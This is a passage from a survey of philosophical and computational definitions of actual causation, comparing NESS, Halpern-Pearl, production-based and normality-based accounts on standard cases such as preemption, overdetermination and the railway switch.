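*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) handles larger models by changing the question. Its running example is a bank that checks the credit of men only and rejects everyone else. Alice has bad credit, and the bank rejects her. A better score would not have helped, because the bank would not have checked it, and being a man would not have helped either, because she would have failed the check. Under the but-for test, therefore, neither her gender nor her credit is a cause. But if we hold fixed the fact that Alice did not fail a credit check, a man in her place would have got the loan, so her gender was a cause of the rejection. SHAP, a widely used method for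 attributing a model's output to its inputs, tends to divide responsibility about evenly between gender and credit.

The Halpern-Pearl definitions require at least one witness, whereas Urbaniak and colleagues average over many. They assign probabilities to sets of candidate causes, to sets of variables to hold fixed, and to the alternative values a candidate might take. A candidate's score combines how far the outcome would persist if the candidate kept its value with how far the outcome would change if the candidate changed. A computer can estimate the average by sampling, without going through every set. Urbaniak and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a candidate's score is positive exactly when the candidate is an actual cause in Halpern's sense. In a synthetic model that included preemption and overdetermination, the scores agreed with the verdicts of actual causation in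 all ten checks. With a 60-minute limit on inexpensive hardware, the method also worked on models well beyond the size at which exact search became infeasible.

Sampling can miss a witness if few sets reveal the dependence, and in the worst case finding one takes as much computation as a full search. The method also requires a trained probabilistic model that can simulate counterfactuals. But it can distinguish degrees of causation. In one example, someone drops a lit match beside a fuel pump and starts a fire. In another, the match falls far away and sets light to a passing squirrel, which runs to the pump and starts the fire there. Dropping the match is a cause in both cases because each has a witness. A weighted average can give the second a lower score if the analyst has given little weight to such unlikely events.

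## What do definitions based on sufficiency, production or regularity offer instead?

The Halpern-Pearl definitions all require some arrangement of circumstances in which the outcome would not occur without its cause. In an older tradition, something counts as a cause if, together with other things that actually happened, it was enough to bring the outcome about. Either gunman's bullet was enough to kill the victim, whatever the other gunman did, so we can call both shots causes without imagining that anyone held his fire.

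### Sufficient conditions and the NESS test

The philosopher J. L. Mackie gave the idea a well-known form in 1965. Suppose someone starts a fire by striking a match. Striking the match and the presence of oxygen were together sufficient for the fire, but neither was sufficient alone. The combination was not necessary, since lightning could have started a fire too. Mackie called a condition like striking the match an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition.

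Richard Wright, whose example of the two fires appeared earlier, proposed a similar test for the law. His NESS test (for "necessary element of a sufficient set") counts a condition as a cause if it belonged to a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome but would not have been sufficient without it. For the two gunmen, where D = G1 or G2, the test works as follows.

1. The first gunman fired, so G1 = 1 is an existing condition.
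2. The set containing only G1 = 1 is sufficient for the death, because D = 1 whatever the value of G2.
3. Without G1 = 1 the set is empty, and an empty set does not guarantee the death, since it leaves open that nobody fired.

The first shot is therefore a cause, and so is the second by the same reasoning. The set containing both shots is also sufficient, and it would remain so without either one, but the test requires only one sufficient set in which the shot is necessary.

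Whether the test can handle preemption depends on what "sufficient" means. If it means that the outcome follows logically from the equations and the chosen facts, Billy's throw passes, because once he throws, either Suzy's rock shatters the bottle or his does. Andreas and Günther (2024) point out in *A Regularity Theory of Causation* that adding the fact that Billy missed does not rule his throw out. If Billy threw and still missed, Suzy's rock must have hit first, so the bottle shattered. The logic is sound, but the inference goes backwards from Billy's miss to Suzy's hit, and no causal process runs in that direction.

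Backward reasoning also explains Lewis's complaint that regularity theories confuse causes with side effects. Suppose low pressure makes a barometer fall and then brings a storm. If nobody has tampered with the barometer, its fall guarantees that the pressure is low, and so that a storm will come. Andreas and Günther describe the general form of this case and conclude that Mackie's and Wright's tests both wrongly count one effect as a cause of the other.

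Wright's answer was to distinguish causal from logical sufficiency. A set of conditions is causally sufficient only if it fulfils the whole "if" part of a causal law whose "then" part is the outcome, and causal laws run in one direction. Wright was sceptical that structural equations could capture this, while Pearl thought that the language of necessity and sufficiency could not. Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, argues that they were closer than they supposed, because an equation in a causal model is itself a law with a direction. He restates the test in two steps:

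- X = x is a *direct* NESS cause of Y = y if X = x and some other actual values W = w together make the equation for Y yield y, whatever values the remaining variables take, but W = w alone does not.
- X = x is a NESS cause of Y = y if a chain of direct NESS causes leads from one to the other.

This version handles late preemption. Suzy's throw guarantees her hit, and her hit guarantees the shattering, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw could affect the bottle only through BH, which is 0. His throw did nothing to make it 0, because Suzy's hit was enough for that, so no chain leads from his throw to the shattering. The barometer is no longer a problem either, since it does not appear in the equation for the storm.

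Unlike the older Halpern-Pearl definitions, the NESS test also does not count something as a cause if it could have contributed only through a process that never ran. Suppose a lamp lights if its switch is on and the mains supply is working, and a battery lights it whenever the mains fails. The mains has failed, the switch is on, and the battery is lighting the lamp. Beckers shows that in a model with this form, the updated Halpern-Pearl definition makes the switch a cause of the light, because the light would depend on the switch if the mains were working. The switch is not a cause under the NESS test, because it could contribute only together with a working mains supply, and the mains has failed.

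The verdict can still depend on how an equation is written. Suppose a major and a sergeant both order a corporal to charge, and the corporal obeys whoever ranks higher. Most people say that only the major's order caused the charge. In *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, Andreas and Günther write the equation as "charge = major or (sergeant and not major)" and credit Mackie's account with the right answer, since the sergeant's order appears only in combination with the major's silence, and the major was not silent. However, this equation yields the same values as "charge = major or sergeant", which has the form of the two-gunmen case. Beckers thinks that rewriting an equation in an equivalent form should not change the causes, and he rejects an earlier formalisation of NESS partly because it fails this requirement. By his standard, Mackie's account gets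 the right answer here only because of how the equation is written.

The main problem with the NESS test is that its chains of sufficient conditions make too many things count as causes. In one example, Suzy doesn't throw and Billy's rock shatters the bottle. Suzy's not throwing guarantees that her rock doesn't hit. Her rock's not hitting and Billy's throw together guarantee that his rock hits, which his throw alone would not have done, and his hit guarantees the shattering. So the test makes Suzy's *not* throwing a cause of the shattering, which Beckers calls unacceptable. A similar chain makes flipping the railway switch a cause of the train's arrival.

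### Dependence and production

Ned Hall argued in 2004 that people use "cause" for two different relations, dependence and production. The but-for test detects dependence. An event produces an outcome if it brings the outcome about through a chain of intermediate events. Lee and Bareinboim (2026) explain in *Productive Actual Causation* that preemption involves production without dependence, since Suzy's throw produces the shattering but the shattering does not depend on it. An outcome can also depend on an event that does not produce it. Suppose a fighter pilot shoots down an interceptor that would have shot down a bomber, and the bomber goes on to destroy its target. The destruction depends on what the fighter pilot did, but no process runs from the fighter to the target.

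Beckers and Joost Vennekens combined the two relations in papers from 2017 and 2018. For them, dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary, while production is necessary but not sufficient. They understand production in what turned out to be the NESS sense, although they did not know of the connection at the time. In the simpler version of their definition, X = x causes Y = y if

- X = x produces Y = y through a NESS chain, and
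- X has some other value x′ that would not have produced Y = y.

Each gunman's shot is a cause by this definition. The first gunman's shot produced the death, and his not firing would have contributed nothing to it. Flipping the railway switch is not a cause, because leaving it alone would have produced the train's arrival via the left-hand track.

The second condition also excludes the trainee assassin's shot. His not shooting would also have produced the death, because the supervisor would then have shot, so the definition does not count his shot as a cause. Beckers and Vennekens defended this result on probabilistic grounds. The condition excludes Suzy's throw for the same reason, since her not throwing would have let Billy's rock through. The 2018 paper added a timing condition to deal with late preemption cases like this one. Lee and Bareinboim list the 2018 definition as getting Suzy's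 case wrong, but the definition they test has no timing condition, so their result applies only to the simpler version.

Beckers proposed the counterfactual NESS definition as a repair. It compares the paths by which two values of the cause would produce the outcome. X = x is a cause of Y = y if X = x produces Y = y along some path p, and some other value of X would not produce Y = y along p or along any path made up only of variables from p.

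The trainee's shot now qualifies as a cause because it produces the death directly, while his not shooting would have produced it through the supervisor. Suzy's throw also qualifies. It produces the shattering through SH, while her not throwing would have produced it through SH and BH, and BH is not on the first path. If she doesn't throw and Billy's rock breaks the bottle, her not throwing no longer counts as a cause. The actual path then contains both SH and BH, and a throw would have produced the shattering through SH alone, using only variables on that path.

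The railway switch is the main counterexample to this repair. Flipping the switch produces the train's arrival through the right-hand track, and leaving it alone would have produced the arrival through the left-hand track. The two paths contain different variables, so the repair counts the flip as a cause, which Lee and Bareinboim object to. A result like this was unavoidable because the switch and the backup assassin have the same equations once the model includes the trainee's bullet. Beckers and Vennekens denied that either was a cause, while the repair counts both as causes.

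### Leaving the outcome open

Andreas and Günther, inspired by Hall, also regard production as more central to causation than counterfactual dependence, but they define it differently. In *Actual Causation* (2022), they keep the model's equations but remove information about what happened until the model no longer determines whether the effect occurred. They then add the cause. If the effect follows, the cause has brought it about. This definition doesn't require asking what would have happened without the cause.

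They have published several definitions along these lines. The 2025 version, which they call factual difference-making, represents a situation by a set of equations M and a set V of facts about which events occurred and which did not. The expression ⟨M, V⟩ ⊨ E means that the equations and facts together guarantee E. If C and E both occurred, C is a cause of E when one can choose some of the facts, V′ ⊆ V, and some of the equations, M′ ⊆ M, so that

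- **(C1)** ⟨M′, V′⟩ is unsettled on C and E, meaning that it guarantees neither C nor its absence, and neither E nor its absence;
- **(C2)** no larger set of actual facts V″, with V′ ⊂ V″ ⊆ V, would leave both unsettled, so one removes no more than necessary;
- **(C3)** ⟨M′, ∅⟩[V′][C] ⊨ E, meaning that if one starts from the equations alone and imposes first the remaining facts and then C by intervention, E follows;
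- **(C4)** M′ contains the equation of every variable downstream of C; and
- **(C5)** every removed fact whose variable is neither upstream nor downstream of C is more deviant than its opposite.

A fact is deviant if it departs from a default or a norm. Andreas and Günther treat an event as more deviant than its absence unless there is reason not to.

Beckers illustrates the definition with symmetric overdetermination. In the case of the two gunmen, V contains both shots and the death, and M contains only the equation D = G1 or G2. To test whether the first shot is a cause, we remove all three facts and keep the equation. This leaves open whether the first gunman shot and whether the victim died, as (C1) requires. Restoring the second shot would settle that the victim died, so (C2) allows its removal. Adding the first shot guarantees the death, which satisfies (C3). The equation is still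 there, as (C4) requires, and (C5) holds because shooting someone is more deviant than not shooting. The first shot is therefore a cause, and by symmetry so is the second.

(C2) matters more in late preemption. To test Suzy's throw, we keep only the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit. If we also kept Billy's throw, we could infer that Suzy's rock had hit and hence that she had thrown, so we must drop his throw. We then impose Billy's miss by intervention and add Suzy's throw. Her rock hits and the bottle shatters, so her throw is a cause. To test Billy's throw, (C2) again requires us to keep his miss, since keeping it leaves open whether he threw and whether the bottle shattered. Imposing the miss replaces the equation for BH, so we can no longer infer from it that Suzy's rock hit. When we add Billy's throw, we can't infer anything about the bottle, so his throw is not a cause.

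The railway switch does not satisfy (C1). The equations guarantee that the train takes one track or the other and arrives, so removing facts never leaves the arrival undetermined. Dropping the equation for one of the tracks would, but (C4) forbids that.

Halpern and Pearl take the equations as given, but in the 2024 regularity theory, Andreas and Günther try to derive them from true statements about particular events. The theory builds on work by Michael Baumgartner, who removed redundant regularities. In the storm example, low pressure and the storm's other possible causes already account for every storm, so a clause about barometers is redundant and can be removed. Baumgartner's method works only if every type of effect has at least two alternative types of cause. Andreas and Günther accept that this may be true of our world, but they want a theory that would also cover an event with only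 one possible cause. They suggest that the order of events in time could then determine which one is the cause.

The most direct counterexample to the 2025 definition concerns deviancy. Beckers continues the assassin story in a hospital, where a trainee surgeon saves the victim's life by removing the bullet. Her supervisor was ready to operate if the trainee lost her nerve. The equations are the same as for the shooting, provided that the model of the shooting includes the supervisor's intention to step in. We have to remove this intention from both models, because if the supervisor intended to step in but didn't, we could infer that the trainee had acted. Condition (C5) then requires the intention to be deviant. An intention to kill is deviant and an intention to save a patient is not, so the definition implies that the trainee assassin caused the death but that the trainee surgeon did not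 cause the patient's survival. It is hard to see why whether the trainee saved a life should depend on her supervisor's good character.

In *What Does It Take To Make A Difference?*, Beckers raised a more basic objection to one of the 2021 definitions, arguing that it allowed one event to cause another without being among the second event's causal ancestors.

Ackermans (2025), in *Factual Difference-Making is Equivalent to a Counterfactual Theory*, also worries that such a definition requires a new and difficult kind of reasoning. People are used to imagining that Suzy didn't throw, but not that she neither threw nor failed to throw. He shows that an equivalent definition doesn't need to leave open whether she threw. It starts from a complete situation in which neither child throws and the bottle stays intact. The only thing this situation shares with what happened is that Billy's rock doesn't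 hit. If we hold that fixed and add Suzy's throw, the bottle shatters.

### Requiring every step to be a cause

Lee and Bareinboim, of the Causal AI Lab at Columbia University, combine dependence and production without a ranking of deviancy. On their definition of productive actual causation, X = x causes Y = y if there is an alternative value x′ and a witness that sets some variables W to values w′. The values w′ need not be actual, but W may include only variables that would keep their actual values if X were set to x′. Three conditions must hold:

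- **Dependence.** Under [X←x′, W←w′], Y no longer has the value y, and intervening on only some of these variables could not have changed Y, whatever values one gave those in W.
- **Production.** Some path leads from X to Y on which every intermediate variable lies outside W, changes its value under this intervention, and is itself a cause of Y = y by the same definition.
- **Asymmetry.** In the model where X is set to x′, X = x′ does not satisfy the first two conditions for Y = y.

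The definition refers to itself, but checking it always ends because each intermediate variable is closer to the outcome than the one before.

For the first gunman, the witness sets G2 to 0, which the rule allows because the second gunman doesn't react to the first. The victim then lives if the first gunman doesn't shoot, and neither change alone would have saved him. The shot affects the death directly, so there are no intermediate steps to check. Asymmetry holds because, once the first gunman has held his fire, making him shoot could never save the victim.

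Suzy's throw is a cause of the shattering too. Billy's throw is the only other variable that would stay the same if she didn't throw, so the witness sets it to 0, and the bottle survives when neither child throws. Her throw works through her hit, which changes under the intervention and is itself a cause. Billy's throw also has a witness that satisfies dependence, for example one that stops Suzy's rock from hitting. But his throw could produce the shattering only through his hit, which is 0 in reality and still 0 when neither rock hits, so that step doesn't change and production fails.

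The restriction on witnesses rules out the railway switch as a cause. Both tracks respond to the switch, so neither can be in the witness, and unless one is, the train arrives whichever way the switch is set. Ruling out other switches requires the asymmetry condition. Suppose a selector passes on one of two signals, both of which are on, so the output is on whichever signal it selects. A witness that turns off the unselected signal makes the output depend on the selector. But if the selector had been in the other position, turning off the signal it then left unselected would have revealed the same dependence. The asymmetry condition therefore rules out the selector's position as a cause.

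As written, the production condition also requires each intermediate step to use the same witness as the original cause, which is too strict. Suppose a captain orders two riflemen to fire and both do, so that the prisoner's death depends on the order. No witness is available for the order, because both riflemen respond to it, but each rifleman's shot passes the test only with a witness that stops the other. Lee and Bareinboim count the order as a cause by giving the rifleman a witness of his own. Their algorithm does the same, so they seem to intend the looser reading.

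That algorithm runs in polynomial time if one limits both the number of direct influences on each variable and the length of the longest path. On random models whose variables each had two possible values and at most three direct influences, it typically took under a second for 20 variables. The paper's implementations of the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, the Beckers-Vennekens definition and counterfactual NESS all exceeded a ten-second limit on models with more than about 12 variables.

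| Definition | Each gunman's shot | Suzy's throw | Billy's throw | Trainee's shot | Flipping the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NESS, with chains | Cause | Cause | Not a cause | Cause | Cause |
| Beckers and Vennekens, without timing | Cause | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Counterfactual NESS | Cause | Cause | Not a cause | Cause | Cause |
| Factual difference-making (2025) | Cause | Cause | Not a cause | Cause only if the supervisor's intention is a variable | Not a cause |
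| Productive actual causation | Cause | Cause | Not a cause | Cause only if the supervisor's intention is a variable | Not a cause |

Lee and Bareinboim present their definition as the first to classify all the standard cases correctly, including switches and preemption, using only a causal model. However, their comparison includes only late preemption. In an appendix on early preemption, where the backup withdraws on seeing the first agent act, the definition gives what most people would call the wrong answer. In the example, a supervisor shoots only if a trainee does not (S = not T), and the victim dies if either shoots (D = T or S). The supervisor's shot responds to the trainee's, so no witness is available, and the victim dies whether or not the trainee shoots. The definition therefore does not count the trainee's shot as a cause.

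They reply that such a model does describe a switch, and that anyone who sees preemption in the story should represent it in the model. One way is to include in the outcome how it came about. Suppose Alice and Bob each send a file to a server that keeps only the first. If the outcome is that Alice's file appeared, only Alice caused it, but if the outcome is that some file appeared, both did. Similarly, the trainee's shot is a cause of the victim's dying *by the trainee's hand*. The other way uses a legal doctrine that a voluntary act by another person breaks a causal chain. If the supervisor's decision was voluntary, one can treat it as independent of the trainee's and hold it fixed.

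Recording the killer's identity changes the question, since the court may only want to know who caused the death. The legal doctrine does not help if the backup is a machine that fires automatically when the trainee fails to. A smaller change to the model also gives the common verdict that the trainee is a cause. Lee and Bareinboim leave the supervisor's readiness to act in the context, where no witness can alter it. If it is an ordinary variable I, with S = I ∧ ¬T, it doesn't respond to the trainee, so a witness may set it to 0. The death then depends on the trainee's shot, and the other conditions hold. The verdict therefore depends on whether the modeller takes the supervisor's readiness to act as given.

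## Can judgments about examples decide between definitions?

Papers on actual causation tend to describe a few stories, state which events most people would call causes, and show that a new definition agrees with those judgments where its rivals do not. Clark Glymour and eight colleagues criticised this method in *Actual Causation: A Stone Soup Essay* (2010). They accepted that a correct account might exist, but argued that nobody would find it by generalising from judgments about a tiny fraction of the possible cases.

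A rough count shows how small the fraction is. Suppose every variable has two values, and the variables come in a fixed order so that each may depend on any of the earlier ones. An equation for a variable with k predecessors assigns 0 or 1 to each of the 2^k combinations of their values, so there are 2^(2^k) possible equations. Multiplying these numbers together for n variables gives 2^(2^n − 1) models, counting the first variable's value as part of the model.

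| Variables | Possible equations for the last variable | Possible models |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 128 |
| 4 | 256 | 32,768 |
| 5 | 65,536 | about 2.1 billion |
| 6 | about 4.3 billion | about 9.2 × 10¹⁸ |

Many of these models differ only in the names of their variables or in which value the modeller writes as 1. Even if we merge these duplicates, more than 550,000 models with five variables remain, and the usual model of Suzy and Billy is one of them.

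A small sample can still be representative, and simple stories help to isolate a single factor. But philosophers chose many of their stories because an earlier definition handled them badly, which is no reason to expect those stories to represent other cases. Some problems also appear only in larger cases. For instance, the original and updated Halpern-Pearl definitions handle Livengood's election well until a third candidate with no votes is added. Even very small models can produce unexpected cases. In *Actual Causality*, a review of Halpern's 2016 book of the same title, Rosenberg and Glymour describe a three-variable case that they believe nobody had discussed before. A gang leader and an obedient henchman shoot a victim at the same moment. Either bullet alone would have been fatal, and the henchman shoots if and only if the leader does.

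Glymour and his colleagues also complained that the diagrams in this literature are almost always ambiguous. A typical diagram has an arrow from each variable to every variable whose equation contains it. In the gang story, arrows run from the leader's shot to the henchman's and from both shots to the death. The backup assassin story has the same pattern of arrows, although the supervisor shoots only if the trainee does not. A story from Halpern's book also has this pattern. In it, A sets a switch to the left or right, B sees this and sets a second switch the same way, and a bulb lights because the two match. Twenty sets of equations fit these three arrows, since the second act can copy or reverse the first, and ten different equations make the outcome depend on both acts.

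Diagrams also often leave out a system's initial state, and Glymour and his colleagues thought that this affects people's judgments. Halpern reports the intuition that B's action caused the bulb to light and A's did not. Rosenberg and Glymour object that the story gives no initial state. If both switches began on the left with the bulb lit, A put out the light by moving to the right, and B restored it. If both began in a neutral position, A only determined which way B had to move to light the bulb.

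### Same equations, different judgments

Writing out the equations removes the ambiguity of the diagrams, but two stories can have the same equations and actual values and people may still judge them differently. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, call this the problem of isomorphism. In one of their examples, an assassin carries poison but decides not to use it. A bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's coffee anyway, and the victim drinks it and survives. Most people deny that the antidote caused the victim's survival, because there was no poison to neutralise.

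Let N = 1 mean that the assassin leaves the poison out, B = 1 that the bodyguard adds the antidote, and VS = 1 that the victim survives. The equation is VS = N or B, and all three variables are 1. The two gunmen case has the same form, D = G1 or G2. The updated Halpern-Pearl definition counts each gunman's shot as a cause, so it must count the antidote too. As with the switch and the backup assassin, no rule based only on the equations and the actual values can treat the two cases differently.

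Halpern and Hitchcock address this problem by adding a normality ordering to the model. The ordering compares situations, each of which gives a value to every variable, and s ⪰ s′ means that s is at least as normal as s′. "Normal" can mean common, morally or legally expected, or in good working order. For a witness to count, the situation that results from setting X to x′ and W to w, in which the outcome is absent, must now also be at least as normal as the actual situation. The idea comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller, who observed that people imagining how an event might have been avoided tend to change its exceptional features rather than its routine ones.

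For the gunmen, the witness is a situation in which nobody shoots. This is more normal than what happened, so both shots remain causes. For the antidote, the witness is a situation with poison and no antidote. It is less normal than the actual situation because it includes poison, but more normal because it lacks an antidote, which people don't usually put in coffee. Halpern and Hitchcock treat the two situations as incomparable, so the witness fails the test and the antidote is not a cause.

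This solution needs an ordering that leaves some pairs of situations unranked. In Halpern's *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), every situation has a numerical rank. In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2011), Halpern and Hitchcock ranked the coffee 0 if it contains neither substance, 1 if it contains one, and 2 if it contains both. They concluded that the antidote was not a cause, but their ranks imply that it was. The actual situation and the witness each involve one substance, so both have rank 1, and the witness is normal enough for the antidote to count as a cause.

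Another solution is to change the model without appealing to normality. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest adding a variable for whether the antidote neutralises any poison. Because it neutralised none, the definition no longer gives the original verdict, and they call this solution arguably preferable. As in the loader example, either solution works, so the example doesn't show whether the definition or the model was at fault.

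Their second pair of examples is harder. Two bodyguards want to look as if they have foiled a poisoning. The first adds an antidote to a drink, and the second adds poison only after seeing this. Let A stand for adding the antidote, P for adding the poison and VS for the victim's survival. The equations are then P = A and VS = A or not P. Writing T for A, S for "not P" and D for VS turns these into the equations of the backup assassin. Yet many people deny that the antidote saved the victim, because adding it led to the only danger the victim faced.

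In the witness, the second bodyguard adds poison although there is no antidote. If poison and antidote are both abnormal, the witness contains one fewer abnormal act than the actual situation, so the antidote still counts as a cause. To avoid this, Halpern and Hitchcock rank the second bodyguard's possible policies instead of the single acts. Never adding poison is the most normal, adding it only after the antidote comes next, and adding it regardless is the least normal. The witness requires the least normal policy, so it no longer makes the antidote a cause. Adding a variable for the second person's intentions lets them treat the backup assassin in the same way, since murderous intentions are abnormal in both stories. The ordering is reasonable, but they arrived at it by noticing that a simpler one gave the wrong answer.

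Rosenberg and Glymour argue that adding the normality test makes the modified definition give wrong verdicts in cases it otherwise gets right. In the witness for Suzy's throw, Billy's well-aimed rock misses, which is less normal than what happened, so her throw no longer counts as a cause. Halpern answers that the situation "does not seem so abnormal", but Rosenberg and Glymour think this assumes what he needs to show. The test also rules out a gardener's watering as a cause of the plants' survival, because neglecting them would be less normal than watering them.

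Halpern handles the gardener example by preferring the candidate cause with the most normal witness. For the bulb example, he also counts the interventions a witness requires. Each variable held at its actual value then counts against the witness, even though the modified definition works by holding variables at their actual values.

### Does normality make causation subjective?

Many philosophers think that what caused a fire cannot depend on anyone's norms. Halpern and Hitchcock list the worries that causation would then be subjective, socially constructed, value-laden, dependent on context, and vague. They reply that objectivity lies in the causal model, which *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013) calls "the objective core of causation". Once a modeller has chosen suitable variables, the world determines which equations hold, and in principle one can test them by intervening.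 On this view, actual causation is a more specialised notion that people apply afterwards, particularly to assign responsibility. Experiments do find that norms affect how people apply it.

Lewis called picking out "the" cause "invidious discrimination" and left it out of his analysis. Halpern and Hitchcock agree that practical and social considerations guide this selection. But they think the same considerations distinguish the antidote from the gunman's shot, so a definition of actual causation has to include them. They add that people can argue rationally about norms, as lawyers do. A court may judge a broken seat belt a cause of a death if the belt fell short of the legal standard, but it will blame the circumstances of the accident if the belt met the standard and broke under extreme force.

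These replies may justify the use of norms, but they make examples less useful as tests. Suppose flowers die in hot weather because a neighbour does not water them. Some philosophers deny that an omission can be a cause, some count all such omissions as causes, some give them a secondary status, and some think it depends on whether the neighbour had a duty to water the flowers. Halpern and Hitchcock construct a normality ordering to fit each view. These orderings describe the disagreement well, but a definition that can be made to fit all four views gains no support from fitting any one of them. Halpern and Hitchcock acknowledge that a modeller can make any causal claim false by ranking the actual situation as more normal than every possible witness.

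### Rival models of the railway switch

Verdicts can also change with the choice of variables, even without any appeal to norms. Halpern and Hitchcock's 2011 paper compares three models of the railway switch. All three include a variable SW for flipping the switch, which sends the train to the right, and a variable A for the train's arrival.

| Other variables | Equation for arrival | Updated definition | Modified definition |
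|---|---|---|---|
| None | A = 1 | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| RT and LT: the train takes the right or left track | A = RT or LT | Cause | Cause |
| RB and LB: the right or left track is blocked | A = (SW and not RB) or (not SW and not LB) | Cause | Part of a cause |

In the third model, neither track is actually blocked. The updated definition allows a witness in which the left track is blocked, and the arrival then depends on the flip. The modified definition does not allow this witness. But the train would not have arrived if the switch had been left alone and the left track had been blocked, and neither change alone would have stopped it. Under the modified definition, the flip and the clear left track are therefore a cause together.

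Halpern and Hitchcock point out that the first model cannot represent a train that fails to arrive. They object to the second because a train cannot be on both tracks at once, so RT and LT are arguably not independent, and an intervention that sets both to 1 makes no sense. They recommend the third for anyone who wants to consider blocked tracks. Their objection to the second model matters because that model gives the switch story the same form as the backup assassin story. If modellers should avoid it, a definition need not treat the two stories alike.

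The complaint comes from a more general attempt to say what makes a model apt, meaning suitable for deciding what caused what. The 2011 paper proposes several requirements:

- Different variables should not be logically related. No intervention can make Martha say "hello" loudly without saying "hello".
- The values of one variable should exclude each other. A variable that is 1 if Suzy's rock hits and 0 if Billy's does cannot represent both rocks hitting. In a model that uses it, the shattering never depends on Suzy's throw.
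- Variables need enough values to show how the system works. A model of the major and the sergeant, for example, must allow them to give conflicting orders, or the major's priority will not appear in the equations.
- The equations should predict interventions correctly. Suppose a careless camper will start a forest fire in June unless a fire in May cancels the trip. If one variable covers both months, the equations imply that starting a fire in June would send the camper on the trip.

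These requirements rule out bad models but may leave more than one good one, and Halpern and Pearl accept that the final choice is subjective. Halpern and Hitchcock also suggested that a verdict deserves more trust if it stays the same as one adds variables. In *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, Halpern (2014) found that under the updated definition, an event can alternate between cause and non-cause indefinitely, even if each new variable preserves all the relations among the old ones. Under suitable assumptions about normality, the verdict can change only once, from cause to non-cause.

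In the same paper, Halpern defends the updated definition against published counterexamples, including one by Glymour and his colleagues. For each, he gives two stories that fit the original model but prompt different judgments, then refines the model until the definition gives the expected answers. He also shows that adding variables can always make the 2005 revision of the original definition unnecessary. If this kind of remodelling is always allowed, we cannot use any story to choose between the original and updated definitions.

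McDonald (2022), in *Actual Causation: Apt Causal Models and Causal Relativism*, explains why an independent account of apt models is needed. Philosophers usually test definitions on models that seem natural, but a model may seem natural because it already reflects what they believe about the causes. Getting the right answer from such a model is weak evidence for a definition. McDonald requires an apt model to be accurate, and argues that accuracy, and therefore causation, is relative to a set of background possibilities. Whether the flip caused the arrival could then depend on whether we count a blocked track as a possibility, and people who disagree about the switch might both be right.

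### A changing account of the switch

Even philosophers who rely on the switch have changed their minds about what it shows. Beckers traces this through the seven definitions that Andreas and Günther published between 2020 and 2025. In most of their papers they criticise rival definitions for failing to distinguish a switch from a backup. At first they distinguished the two by structure alone. In 2022 they considered two further models of the switch, criticised Halpern for relying on normality, and showed that their own definition gave the same verdict on all three models without appealing to normality. By 2024 they needed a condition about deviance to get that verdict on the two further models.

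Beckers argues that this leaves Andreas and Günther with a dilemma. If structure separates a switch from a backup, then by their own earlier standards, their later definitions are wrong about several versions of the switch. If deviance separates the two, those definitions fail whenever the backup is not deviant. All three of the latest definitions fail on one such case, the story of the trainee surgeon, which Beckers calls "Backup 2". Under the second option, Andreas and Günther can also no longer object that rival definitions miss a structural difference.

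Beckers concludes that intuitions their own proponents have revised cannot serve as fixed data. This seems too strong for the two basic stories, since six of the seven definitions count the backup case as causation and the switch case as not. The conclusion is more reasonable for the variants, where the verdicts did change, and a definition must get variants right to help with new cases. The surgeon case is also a problem for Halpern and Hitchcock's normality test. A situation in which neither doctor operates is less normal than what happened, so it cannot serve as a witness for the trainee.

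Examples cannot settle every disagreement between definitions. Beckers proves that Andreas and Günther's 2025 definition, which they present as an alternative to regularity and counterfactual theories, is equivalent to one of their 2024 regularity theories and to a version based on what would follow if the cause were absent. All three agree on every model, so a preference for one of them needs a reason other than examples.

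### What a clear case can do

An example can still count against a definition if nearly everyone shares the judgment about it and would be reluctant to give that judgment up. Rosenberg and Glymour's gang example is a good candidate. Let GS be the leader's shot, HS the henchman's shot and ED the death, with HS = GS and ED = GS or HS. If the leader had not shot, neither would the henchman, so the leader's shot passes the but-for test. If only the henchman had not shot, the leader's bullet would still have killed the victim. When the modified definition is applied to the henchman's shot, it cannot treat the leader's shot as absent, because that shot actually occurred. It also cannot count the two shots together as a cause, because the leader's shot is already a cause by itself. Under this definition, the henchman's shot is therefore not even part of a cause.

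Rosenberg and Glymour call this result "morally intolerable". It is hard to disagree, because the henchman's shot would have killed the victim by itself. The original and updated definitions count his shot as a cause, since they allow a witness in which the leader does not shoot. Halpern, however, accepts the modified definition's result. Rosenberg and Glymour themselves think the same result is correct for a machine described by the same equations, where an engineer who replaces the first faulty component also corrects the second.

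A defender who wants the henchman's shot to count as a cause could add a variable, as Halpern did for the two gunmen. The new variable, OL, represents the leader's bullet striking alone, so OL = GS and not HS, and ED = OL or HS. Both bullets struck, so OL is 0. If we hold OL at 0 and set HS to 0, the victim lives, which makes the henchman's shot a cause under the modified definition. But in this witness, the leader shoots alone and his bullet somehow fails to strike. A normality ordering that excludes far-fetched witnesses would probably exclude this one, so the added variable helps only if the defender gives up using such an ordering to handle the antidote example.

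## What is the concept of an actual cause for?

Philosophers often justify analysing causation by pointing to other concepts that depend on it, such as responsibility, rational decision-making and knowledge. According to UC Irvine's abstract for Hitchcock's 2017 talk *What does Philosophy Need from a Theory of Causation?*, the resulting analyses often do little to clarify those concepts, partly because they focus on actual causation. Beckers instead takes a functional approach, starting from the uses of the concept and working out what it would have to be like to serve them well. If this approach succeeds, philosophers could judge definitions without having to agree about examples involving rocks and trains.

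### A concept with no obvious job

Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, raised the question with a version of the backup assassin story. Assassin poisons Victim's drink, and Backup would have poisoned it otherwise. The equations are enough for prediction and planning, since a friend could work out from them that saving Victim requires stopping both poisoners. The judgment that Assassin caused the death and Backup did not seems to add nothing to this. That judgment also depends on ignoring Backup, the step that Beckers later questioned.

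Hitchcock and Knobe argue that a causal model includes every factor someone *could* change to alter the outcome, whereas the actual causes are the factors someone *should* change. Suppose a student gets an F on a test. She would have avoided it if a lion had eaten her teacher, or if she had drunk less the night before. Both counterfactuals may be true, but only the second can help her do better on the next test.

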